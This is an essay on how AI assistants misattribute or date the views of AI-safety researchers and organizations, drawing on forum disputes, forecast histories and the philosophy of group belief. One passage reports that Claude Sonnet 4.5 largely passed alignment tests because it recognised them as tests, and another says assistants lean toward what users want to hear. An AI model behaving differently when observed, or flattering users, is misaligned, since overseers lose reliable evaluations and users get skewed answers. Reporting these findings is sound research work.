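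The two were defending claims that require different evidence. A single quotation can refute the claim that Amodei has never warned of catastrophe. It hardly affects a claim about a company's usual message. Testing that would require collecting many of the company's statements, deciding how prominent each one was, and counting how many convey serious danger, which nobody in the exchange did. An assistant that found the 25% figure could correctly report that Amodei said it, but the figure would not settle which of the two was right.

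Bensinger later told Shlegeris that he had described the cluster in a "needlessly confusing and sloppy way". He had combined views that Amodei and some other leading figures seemed to hold at the time with broader habits that he traced to decisions from many years earlier, which left it unclear who held which views and when. He apologized for sounding as if he was criticizing all past and present staff of the funder, and said he already thought that many of them had very reasonable views.

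Bensinger told Alexander that he had worded the three views to bring out what he saw as their flaws, and did not expect anyone to endorse them as written. He had hoped this was obvious and apologized to anyone it had confused. He chose this wording because years of milder conversations had not led to the rethinking he thought was needed.

A commenter who partly agreed with him argued that a summary of someone's view does not always have to pass the Ideological Turing Test, but that the writer should say when it isn't meant to. That seems right for criticism, since a critic may want to show what a position amounts to, and its holders will often dislike the result. But such a summary is an argument about the view, and an assistant that takes it from the post and reports it as what Amodei or Cotra thinks misattributes it.

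### Two questions about Ajeya Cotra

The same commenter then wrote that Cotra had said things a few years earlier that were closer to two of the three views, the one about unseen dangers and the one about playing down concerns. Cotra is best known for a long 2020 report that used comparisons with biology to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. A separate dispute, over whether that report represented Open Philanthropy's own position, came up in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*.

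Someone else in the thread remembered nothing of the kind and suspected a faulty memory or a strained interpretation. This skeptic asked ChatGPT to search the report and then the rest of Cotra's writing for anything that fit the two views as Bensinger had worded them. The skeptic took the reply to mean that it had found nothing. The closest match was Cotra's frequent caveats, such as a note that the report was unfinished and did not represent her employer's view.

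The skeptic took ChatGPT's answer as a no, but the commenter who had made the claim read the same transcript as a partial yes. ChatGPT had written that there were "clear resonances" with both views, although mostly as caveats about method and not as direct endorsements. The two disagreed about this answer before anyone changed the question.

The commenter then asked ChatGPT to reword the two views in more neutral language that someone might plausibly endorse and that still closely implied the originals. ChatGPT gave a qualified yes for the reworded view about unseen dangers and a strong yes for the one about communication.

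ChatGPT's rewording changed the claims a great deal. In Bensinger's version, worried people should coordinate as much as possible to play down their concerns. In ChatGPT's version, they should be "selective and disciplined" in presenting those concerns, and emphasize messages that preserve credibility and attract allies. The rewording dropped the coordination and any suggestion of making the danger sound smaller than people believed it was. Many people who say exactly what they think would accept the milder version.

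The skeptic replied that the evidence did not support the original claim. One of ChatGPT's examples was Cotra's stated concern that making the report look too slick or official might increase interest in building more capable AI. The commenter agreed that this example was largely irrelevant and did not want to defend ChatGPT's reasoning. They also agreed that ChatGPT had found no clear quotations, but still thought it had found something.

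Neither search could have settled much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of researchers hold the harsh view, that worried people should play down the danger to gain influence, and that 80% accept the mild version, including everyone who holds the harsh one. Learning that Halvorsen accepts the mild version then raises the chance that she holds the harsh one only from 10% to 12.5% (0.10/0.80).

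Failing to find the harsh wording is just as uninformative, because people rarely describe their own opinions in a critic's terms. If one in a hundred people who hold the view would ever write such a sentence, and nobody else would, then finding none in Halvorsen's work lowers the chance that Halvorsen holds the view from 10% to 9.9%.

A more useful question would describe the view in words its holders could accept and other people would not. For instance, someone could look for passages in which Halvorsen advises researchers to give the public a lower risk estimate than their own if this helps them keep their influence. Suppose a search would find such a passage for 60% of people who hold the harsh view and, through misreading or bad phrasing, for 5% of everyone else. Finding one would raise the chance that Halvorsen holds the harsh view from 10% to about 57%, and finding none would lower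 it to about 4.5%.

| Question | Chance after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|
| Does she accept the mild version? | 12.5% | 0% |
| Has she written the harsh version? | 100% | 9.9% |
| Has she advised understating the risk? | 57% | 4.5% |

The first two questions would be decisive if they got the less likely answer, but they seldom will. In the Cotra dispute, each person asked a question whose most likely answer agreed with what they already thought, perhaps without meaning to. The skeptic used Bensinger's own words, which is the obvious way to test whether someone said something like them, and the commenter had a fair point that no one would endorse those words as written.

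The commenter was also only about 75% confident that the evidence was in writing somewhere they could find it, and offered to look for it if it mattered. It might instead have been in private documents or in conversations, which ChatGPT could not have searched. The commenter added that they no longer got this impression from Cotra at all. The exchange does not establish that she ever held either view, so an assistant should not report that she did.

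### What an assistant can check

In the MacAskill dispute, Claude compared a description with a short review. Anyone can check the result by reading both in a few minutes, and MacAskill's reply later supported Claude. In the Cotra dispute, ChatGPT had to form an impression of Cotra's general outlook from years of reports, interviews and posts. To show that she never expressed a view, it would have needed to read everything, including things she never published. The commenter who reworded the question thought that ChatGPT and Claude were much worse at judging what her statements implied or what impression they gave, and did not want to defer to them on either.

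The comparison suggests that assistants check a summary against a given text more reliably than they reconstruct what a person generally thinks. That would fit Onweller and colleagues' finding that citations became less accurate as models gathered more material. But two cases prove little, and these both concerned Bensinger's wording, came to notice only because of a quarrel, and involved models from 2025 and early 2026. MacAskill also said what he thought, while the Cotra exchange contains no answer from her, so it is easier to tell that the first check went well than how badly the second went.

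Assistants can misjudge short texts too. In *Really, man?*, a participant in another LessWrong quarrel complained that ChatGPT, asked to judge the argument, had badly misunderstood something clear-cut. The participant then gave the material to Claude 3.7, which took the opposite side. Both models are now old, but people who ask an assistant to judge an argument usually have a side in it, and assistants tend to lean towards what the user seems to want to hear. Shlegeris had already made up his mind about Bensinger's description when he consulted Claude.

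Someone using an assistant this way can reduce the problem by leaving out which side they are on and asking for passages that count for and against each sentence of the description. They can also ask the assistant to judge a second description that the holder has already accepted. If the assistant calls that one unfair too, its objection is weak evidence that the first is unfair. Publishing the exact question lets other people try a different wording, as the commenter in the Cotra dispute was able to do.

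Asking the person is better than guessing, when possible. Bensinger said afterwards that he should have given MacAskill a series of dilemmas, showing what each possible belief seemed to imply and asking which he accepted, instead of arguing against a best guess at MacAskill's views. Bensinger also pointed out that everyone in the discussion was speculating about those views until MacAskill answered.

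People can also write their views down before anyone asks. Alexander (2026) listed his beliefs about AI in *My AI Opinions* in June. He did so after what he called a minor spat over someone misinterpreting them, so that he could refer people to the list. An assistant asked for his view on a topic the list covers can now check its answer against the list and give the date.

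## When the person has changed their mind

Alexander will presumably change his mind about something on his list. If an assistant then reports the June 2026 version as what he thinks, the attribution will be outdated. Such errors are hard to catch because the person really did say it, so a reader who follows the link will find that the source supports the sentence. People make this mistake too. Bensinger's picture of MacAskill, for instance, was based partly on an earlier outlook that MacAskill disputes ever having held.

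### How an old view comes to look current

Suppose Halvorsen wrote a popular post in 2023 predicting that researchers would learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings. In October 2026, she said in a reply under someone else's post that she no longer expected this.

Training data that ends in the summer of 2026 cannot include the reply. A later model may have been trained on it and still give the old view. By then dozens of posts, papers and course reading lists have repeated the prediction, mostly in the present tense ("Halvorsen expects..."), and nobody updated them when she changed her mind. Her reply appears only once or twice, so a model that learns to predict text will probably still associate her name with the prediction.

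Retrieval does not necessarily fix this. Search engines tend to favor pages that many others link to, and people have had three years to link to the 2023 post. The post also matches the question better, because someone who asks whether Halvorsen thinks researchers will be able to read a model's goals is using the post's words, while her reply may contain only "I don't believe this anymore."

Even an assistant that notices the date of the post may leave it out when condensing several pages into a paragraph. If it writes "Halvorsen expects" instead of "In 2023 Halvorsen expected," it presents a 2023 view as current. If someone publishes that paragraph, it becomes another recent page that repeats the old view.

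### Experiments with outdated facts

Researchers have mostly studied this with facts that have a clear answer at any given time, such as who holds an office. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, where a model names someone who used to hold the post, from confabulation, where it names someone who never did. Its examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose training data ends in September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who was still governor when its data ended. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel. But Tuchel had left in December 2020, so the end of the training data explains only the first mistake.

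Models often give answers that were already old when their training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Base models gave the current answer to 4% of prompts, gave a real but older answer to 81%, and made up an answer to the other 15%. Models with further training on example answers declined to answer 54% of the time and made something up 5% of the time. When they did answer, their answers were closer in date to the end of their training data, and the share of current answers rose to 25%.

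A model can also have learned the newer fact and still favor the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined this in four openly available base models, using changes of office holder. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the changes, the model ranked the older holder above the newer one, even though the researchers could get it to produce the newer name. Adding one line with a date to the prompt recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases, which would leave roughly 1% to 4% of all the changes wrong. The researchers also copied a model's internal activity at a single layer from a prompt with a date cue into one without it. This reversed the outdated answer in 72% to 85% of cases, which is further evidence that the model had learned the newer fact.

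*ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, notes in its review of earlier work that models often pick the current answer in a multiple-choice test but write an outdated one when they answer freely. Attributions are nearly always free text, so multiple-choice scores could make an assistant look more up to date than it is.

Outdated documents can also lead a model to give outdated answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions with and without an accompanying passage, and some of the passages were out of date. When given an outdated passage, models often went back to the older information even when they seemed to have learned something newer. An assistant that finds Halvorsen's 2023 post could therefore describe Halvorsen's current position less accurately than one that never searched.

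If an assistant finds both of Halvorsen's statements, it has to decide what kind of conflict it is dealing with. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a system that handles a conflict between time periods by favoring the latest document and mentioning the change, and a conflict between opinions by presenting every viewpoint with its source. Halvorsen's statements are opinions, but they call for favoring the latest and mentioning the change. If the assistant presented them as separate viewpoints, it could report that researchers disagree and cite her on both sides.

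None of these experiments measured outdated attributions directly, and several used small or old models. Changes of opinion are probably harder for models to track than changes of office, though. When a governor leaves office, thousands of pages name the successor, but a researcher may announce a change of mind in one comment. To measure outdated attributions, someone could adapt *HoH* (2025), a benchmark that uses older and newer versions of the same source to check whether an answer is the most current one the documents support. The adapted version could use pairs of dated statements by the same researcher.

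### Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, has left an unusually full record of changing his mind. He is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing one way that superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project listed his forecasts back to 2018 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project takes to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is the date by which he gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving.

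The table adds his later statements and shows what an assistant could accurately have said if its information had stopped at each date.

| Information ends | What the assistant would say about Kokotajlo |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | He gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| December 2020 | He gives about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| January 2025 | His median for AGI is 2027 |
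| April 2025 | His median is 2028 |
| August 2025 | His median is around the end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | His median is December 2030 |
| April 2026 | His median is around the middle of 2029 |
| August 2026 | He gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will become fully automated in 2027 |

The April 2026 date is approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half sooner, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August figure is from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last row is what Kokotajlo told Patel (2026) on November 27 in *AI researchers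 debate what we should do next*.

Kokotajlo moved away from the 2027 date and has partly come back to it, so an assistant whose information stopped in January 2025 would now sound more current than one whose information stopped a year later. An outdated attribution can become roughly right again by luck, but this one would still be wrong in detail, because the 2027 date is now for automated AI research and not for AGI itself. Individual estimates from Lifland and colleagues of the probability of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

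The scenario's title causes a further problem. When it came out, 2027 was the single year its authors thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with new medians, which made the change look about a year larger than it was. Some also attributed dates on the project's website to Kokotajlo when they came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. In its January post, the AI Futures Project listed these errors and said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

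The project also corrected its own pages. In November 2025 it added a note to the scenario explaining that the medians were longer, with a link to "our latest forecasts". But that link's URL is dated January 2026, and the project has published three updates since. The note on the January post is better worded because it directs readers to the project's "views as of April 2026", a description that will stay accurate even if those views change.

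Current attributions can be wrong too. Patel began the November interview by saying that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think everyone was likely to be dead in a couple of years. He thought misaligned AI would probably be in control by then, unless people substantially slowed down the AI companies.

### Neel Nanda on interpretability

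Views of research methods change as well, often in ways that a single number can't capture. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described his earlier views in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025. He said that four or five years earlier, he had thought researchers might come to understand everything important that happens inside a model. He had also thought there was a good chance that this would fail, but considered it worth trying.

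By 2025 Nanda thought the ambitious version of interpretability had not worked out very well. He said he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal", but he did not want listeners to conclude that the field should shrink. That May, he had written in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), speaking for himself, that he did not expect current lines of research, including interpretability, to yield highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. He still recommended interpretability as one layer of defense among several.

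That December, his team announced its own change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Some of the evidence came from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team had predicted that detectors built with the tool would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

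Work at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, but largely because it recognized them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, using a simple technique based on a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team took this as a sign that interpretability can help without a full understanding of the model.

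An assistant relying on old material might say Nanda expects researchers to understand models completely, which is a stronger view than he says he held even at the start. An assistant that had only the headlines about the change might say he has given up on interpretability, but the team said in December that ambitious reverse-engineering was one bet among several, that it could still succeed, and that it should not stop.

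Other people's accounts of Nanda's earlier views need care too. The critical post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* works from a list Nanda made of 20 ways the field might prove useful, but making such a list does not commit him to all 20. His own statements quoted here are a year old or more, so an assistant should date them instead of writing that Nanda "now" thinks this.

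### How quickly views go out of date

A simple model treats a view like a radioactive atom, with the same chance of disappearing in every short period however long it has already lasted. If the rate is λ per year, the chance that someone abandons the view during a tiny fraction of a year, Δt, is about λΔt, and the chance that they keep it is 1 − λΔt. Multiplying the second figure by itself for every such period in t years gives, as the periods become very short:

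probability that the person still holds the view = e^(−λt)

With λ = 0.2, a three-year-old source has about a 55% chance of still being right, since e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55. The table shows how much this probability depends on λ.

| Age of the source | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 3 years | 86% | 55% | 5% |
| 5 years | 78% | 37% | 1% |

The value 0.2 is only an illustration. A better estimate would require asking the same people the same questions for years, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has begun to do. The AI Futures Project's list is a limited substitute, with data on two people. Kokotajlo's median moved by at least a year four times between November 2020 and January 2026, and Lifland's did so seven times between 2021 and January 2026. That is about 1.1 changes per person per year, which would give a three-year-old median only about a 4% chance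 of still being current.

That figure would be far too pessimistic for most opinions, because both men forecast AI for a living and publish regular updates, and a precise date is easier to abandon than a general outlook. The same list includes beliefs they had kept since April 2025, for example that AGI might come soon and that nobody can confidently name the year. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) similarly classifies factual questions by how often their answers change and whether that frequency is stable.

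If a researcher holds both durable and short-lived views, a constant rate for all of them is misleading even if each view follows the model exactly. Suppose half of the researcher's opinions have λ = 0.05 and the other half λ = 1. About 66% of them will survive the first year. By the start of the fourth year, most of the short-lived ones have gone, and about 92% of those that remain will last the year. An opinion that someone has kept for three years is therefore more likely to last another year than a new one, provided the person has restated it, which an old page alone doesn't show.

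Changes also come in bursts. Kokotajlo's median did not move between December 2022 and February 2025, then moved twice within about six months. And the model assumes that people never return to a view they have dropped, but Kokotajlo nearly did.

An assistant can do better than the formula by searching for a later statement. Suppose it would find one for 60% of people who had changed their minds. Under the original assumptions, if a view was stated three years ago and the search finds nothing newer, the chance that the view is still current rises from 55% to about 75%. Companies tend to date their revised policies, but there may be no record of a researcher's change of mind.

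### Why changes are worth recording

A dated change of position often comes with a reason that readers can examine. In early 2025 Kokotajlo said an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark scores and real work had persuaded him to move his median from 2027 to 2028. He added that the real cause was probably events such as slowing gains from pretraining. In November 2025 he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

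He reversed direction the following spring, mostly because of faster progress in coding. The group METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of that length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut one of his requirements for fully automated coding from three-year tasks to one-year tasks. Giving these reasons lets someone who disagrees with his conclusion dispute either one, which an undated "Kokotajlo expects AGI around 2030" would not.

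Dates can also show that several people changed their minds together. In August, Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year. Progress turned out perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without very large jumps. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 the same month, after what he called a good conversation with Greenblatt, and recommended Greenblatt's analysis. A reader who knew only that both had revised their forecasts might think they had done so independently.

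In November 2026 a METR report had a similar effect on many more people. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The report was the biggest single reason that all of them came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

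Knowing the shared reason lets critics address it once. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the changes but argued that people should have made many of them months earlier. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with the position he had endorsed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he says the report is evidence about automating AI research, not about whether automation will lead to superintelligence. If he is right, the many people who changed their minds because of the report all relied on a step it does not support. His second post came soon after the explainer, so an assistant that found only the explainer would already have been out of date.

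Dated forecasts let people check who was right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

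Todd included his own mistakes. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Because he kept the old numbers, readers can use them to decide how much weight to give his next forecast.

Track records depend on when someone checks them. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's longer median timelines made *AI 2027* look too fast. By November, the project estimated that the speedup from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario, although only weeks earlier Todd had put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Being right about the speed of progress is weak evidence that someone is right about alignment.

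### Whether a record punishes people for updating

One objection is that recording every change may discourage people from changing their minds. Kokotajlo's case gives this some support. When his forecasts lengthened, The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc. reported that he was changing his timeline. Forecasters who keep repeating an old number, or never give one, avoid such headlines. If assistants recite old forecasts whenever someone asks about a researcher, more people may decide to keep quiet.

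But Kokotajlo's 2027 and 2030 forecasts are both in wide circulation, and without dates he seems either to contradict himself or to hold whichever view the assistant found. Including the dates and his reasons shows that he was responding to evidence. The AI Futures Project evidently prefers this, since it publishes a history of its own changes and gave its April 2026 update the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

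This reply is convincing for people whose earlier views are well known. It is weaker for someone who made one offhand prediction years ago that nobody remembers, because citing it creates a record that would not otherwise exist. Even for Kokotajlo, a reader who asks what he expects does not need his 2018 forecast. The current view, its date and the latest change are usually enough: "In November 2026 Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027. In August he had expected slower progress, but he changed his forecast largely because of a METR report."

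## Saying what an organization believes

People who write about AI alignment often attribute views to organizations such as Anthropic and OpenAI. "The laboratory thinks X" can mean at least four things, though it reads like a statement about a person. Suppose Halvorsen works at a laboratory with 100 researchers, and X is the claim that today's alignment methods will fail on systems far more capable than people.

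| What the sentence could mean | Possible evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Most members think X | An anonymous survey in which 70 of the 100 agree | The laboratory may have no position on X |
| The leaders think X | The director says so in an interview | Most of the staff may disagree |
| An official document says X | A policy that the board approved | The board may have adopted X only as a cautious assumption |
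| The laboratory acts as if X were true | It postpones training a more capable model | It may have run short of money |

### Two theories of group belief

According to the summative account, a group believes something when all or most of its members do. The philosopher Anthony Quinton defended this idea in 1975, arguing that talk about a group's beliefs is an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. On this account, a good survey of an organization's members could test a claim about what the organization believes.

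Margaret Gilbert gave a well-known counterexample in her book *On Social Facts* (1989). A college has a food committee and a library committee with the same members. All of them think the college serves too much starch. The food committee has discussed this and reached a view, but the library committee has never discussed it. It seems wrong to say that the library committee believes the college serves too much starch, even though every member does.

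Gilbert proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it. Roughly, each member openly shows a willingness to accept the view together with the others, as a body, and they all know this. The members need not believe the view personally, but each owes it to the others not to contradict it when speaking as a member, unless they make clear they are speaking for themselves. This fits how often employees of AI companies say that an opinion is their own.

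The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to Gilbert's account with the example of a hypothetical tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is harmful but agree, for financial reasons, that the company's position will be that it is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company seems to believe that smoking is safe, so it is not lying when it says so, though most people would call that a lie. Other critics, such as K. Brad Wray, argue that Gilbert describes acceptance rather than belief, since people can decide to accept a claim for practical reasons but can't decide to believe it.

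An assistant can leave this argument unsettled and write "the laboratory's policy says" or "most of the staff surveyed think", depending on its evidence. Lackey's example explains why quoting an official position rarely satisfies a company's critics, who may already know the position but doubt that the company means it.

### Three decision-makers and a pause

Even if everyone's opinions are known, combining them can produce a contradiction. Suppose the three people who run a laboratory agree that it should pause development if and only if the risk is high and its safeguards are insufficient.

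| | The risk is high | Safeguards are insufficient | Therefore pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renn | Yes | No | No |
| A third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In the 1980s, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later studied the general version, which Pettit named the discursive dilemma.

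If the three directors vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, they will pause, although two of them oppose pausing. If they vote only on the pause, they will carry on, and the laboratory will have no agreed reason for doing so, because Renn trusts the safeguards and the third director thinks the risk is low.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that any voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions will sometimes leave a question open or give contradictory answers. The rule must work for any combination of consistent individual opinions and treat all members equally. It must also decide every statement in the same way, based only on what members think of that statement. List and Pettit concluded that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.

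If an assistant reads that most of the directors think the risk is high and that most think the safeguards are insufficient, it may report that the laboratory's leaders favor a pause, when only Halvorsen does. If it knows only that they voted against a pause, it may report that they consider the risk low or the safeguards adequate, though most of them reject each claim.

The problem can be common or rare, depending on how opinions are related. If each director accepts each premise with probability a, independently of everything else, the contradiction arises only when one person accepts both premises and the other two accept one each, a different one in each case. The probability is

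6 × a² × a(1 − a) × a(1 − a) = 6a⁴(1 − a)²

With a = 0.6, this probability is about 12%, and it rises in larger groups. If 60% of people accept each premise independently, 36% accept both, so in a group of 101, majorities will accept each premise but reject the conclusion about 96% of the time. Real opinions are not independent, though. People who think the risk is high probably also tend to distrust the safeguards, and if everyone either accepted both premises or rejected both, the contradiction would never arise.

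### When several employees say the same thing

In the April 2026 argument that followed Bensinger's post about effective altruists, Scott Alexander accused MIRI of having a communications strategy to undermine them. Shlegeris replied that he did not think MIRI had such a strategy, and Alexander took back the claim. Alexander explained that some people who worked on MIRI's communications had seemed to be undermining effective altruists, and he had assumed that if enough of them said something in a serious tone, it was in some sense a statement by MIRI. Yudkowsky had since told him that this wasn't true, and Alexander apologized.

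Alexander's assumption was not unreasonable, because communications staff speak for their institute as part of their job. But they also post under their own names, as Bensinger did, and colleagues can share a complaint that their employer hasn't adopted. Alexander inferred a joint decision from evidence about some members. To support the claim about strategy, he would have needed something like a published plan or an account from someone involved in making one.

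He then had trouble finding a better label for the people he was criticizing, who were a few individuals and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. He could not think of one word that covered them without including people he did not object to, and he felt that listing individuals would be more aggressive. An assistant faces the same choice. Naming an organization can implicate dozens of people who never said anything on the subject, while naming individuals makes the criticism more personal.

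A 2024 forum post listed contradictory positions that OpenAI seemed to take, including that it cared a great deal about safety and that it wasn't making anything dangerous. When a commenter asked where OpenAI had said the second of these, the poster could not recall an explicit statement and said it came more from how people at OpenAI spoke. Commenters then found evidence against the attribution, including an OpenAI post which said that the company would operate as if the risks of AGI were existential.

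The author agreed that these were good examples but still thought OpenAI did not act like a company that saw great danger, and cited the recent breakup of a team working on alignment. That argument is legitimate, but it only supports a sentence like "OpenAI does not act as if its products were very dangerous," which should come with a list of actions so that readers can consider whether they have another explanation. Writing "OpenAI says its products aren't dangerous" requires a quotation.

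### Open Philanthropy and a report by one of its staff

Cotra's 2020 report includes a very clear note that it does not represent Open Philanthropy's view. Yudkowsky argued in a LessWrong discussion around the end of 2025 that this note does not absolve the funder. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy sponsored and cited the work, this reflects badly on Open Philanthropy, more so than on Cotra. He prefers to hold responsible the people who choose whose opinions to support, not the people they choose. He also thought that Open Philanthropy had let Cotra's estimate guide it and had promoted the estimate. He would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labeled the estimate as wrong but possibly useful to build on.

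Another participant found this too harsh. Cotra had not claimed much confidence in the report's assumptions or dates, and its footnotes mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner. Two years later she published an update with considerably shorter timelines. The participant saw nothing wrong with sponsoring or citing such a report unless the funder treated it as an authority, and suspected that Yudkowsky was overestimating how attached Open Philanthropy had been to particular views.

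It also matters which part of the report someone attributes to the funder. Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that he had changed the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030, some two decades earlier than hers. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people choose parameters to suit their intuitions, but Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Either way, he used the method without accepting the date, and a funder could have done the same.

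The disclaimer and Yudkowsky's criticism are compatible. Cotra's note shows that the forecast was not an official position. Yudkowsky's claim is partly about responsibility, which Open Philanthropy could bear without believing the forecast, and partly that Open Philanthropy acted on the forecast. A decision that depended on the date, such as turning down a grant because the work would only matter if AI arrived before 2040, would be evidence that it did. An assistant could accurately say that Open Philanthropy published a staff member's forecast centered on roughly 2050, that the report disclaimed institutional endorsement, and that Yudkowsky thinks the forecast guided Open Philanthropy's work anyway.

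Open Philanthropy may not have had an official view. In a forum post about the risk from superintelligence, one of its staff called the post a personal view because "no single institutional view exists". Setting aside other people's opinions, this person thought that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. Around the end of 2024, a staff member wrote that colleagues working on AI often disagreed about which grants were good enough to recommend, and that Open Philanthropy had never decided this by majority vote. Even a full list of its grants would therefore not show what most of the staff thought.

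Writing "Open Philanthropy funds X" could also attribute a position to the wrong organization, since Open Philanthropy recommended grants and donors paid for them. Its largest donor, the foundation Good Ventures, had told it that Good Ventures was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy. But according to a staff member, Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-center policy projects to other donors, so saying that it opposed such work would have attributed the donor's preference to its adviser. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied nearly all the money, putting the figure at 95%, so its preferences mattered most for most applicants. The staff member disputed that figure, but the two agreed that people should stop saying "Open Philanthropy is funding" something. The phrase had been accurate enough in earlier years, when Good Ventures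 almost never turned down a recommendation.

### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Mills (2026) reported in the November 24 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

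The article is good evidence that the doubts exist and that people inside both companies are debating them, but it can't show what share of either company has them. "Many" does not mean "most", and two dozen people would be only 1% of a workforce of 2,400. Nor can we count the doubters by counting the sources, because each source was describing what colleagues thought. People with serious worries may also be more willing to talk to a reporter.

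In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, said whether the strongest models can be safely released, so neither contradicted the employees. An assistant that wrote "employees say the models are unsafe, but the companies disagree" would be inventing a disagreement.

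Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause brings the company's conduct closer to what the worried employees wanted. It doesn't show that the company adopted their view or that the Axios article had any influence, since Anthropic may have made the decision earlier and for narrower reasons.

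The chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on his personal website. He begins with his start as a biologist and his reasons for joining the field, and says that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make. A later section lists voluntary actions by Anthropic. Because the essay contains both his opinions and the company's decisions, an assistant has to work out sentence by sentence whether he is speaking for himself or for Anthropic. "Anthropic has paused general releases" is correct, but "Anthropic believes that AI's risks depend on choices" should probably be "Amodei believes", unless the claim also appears in a company document.

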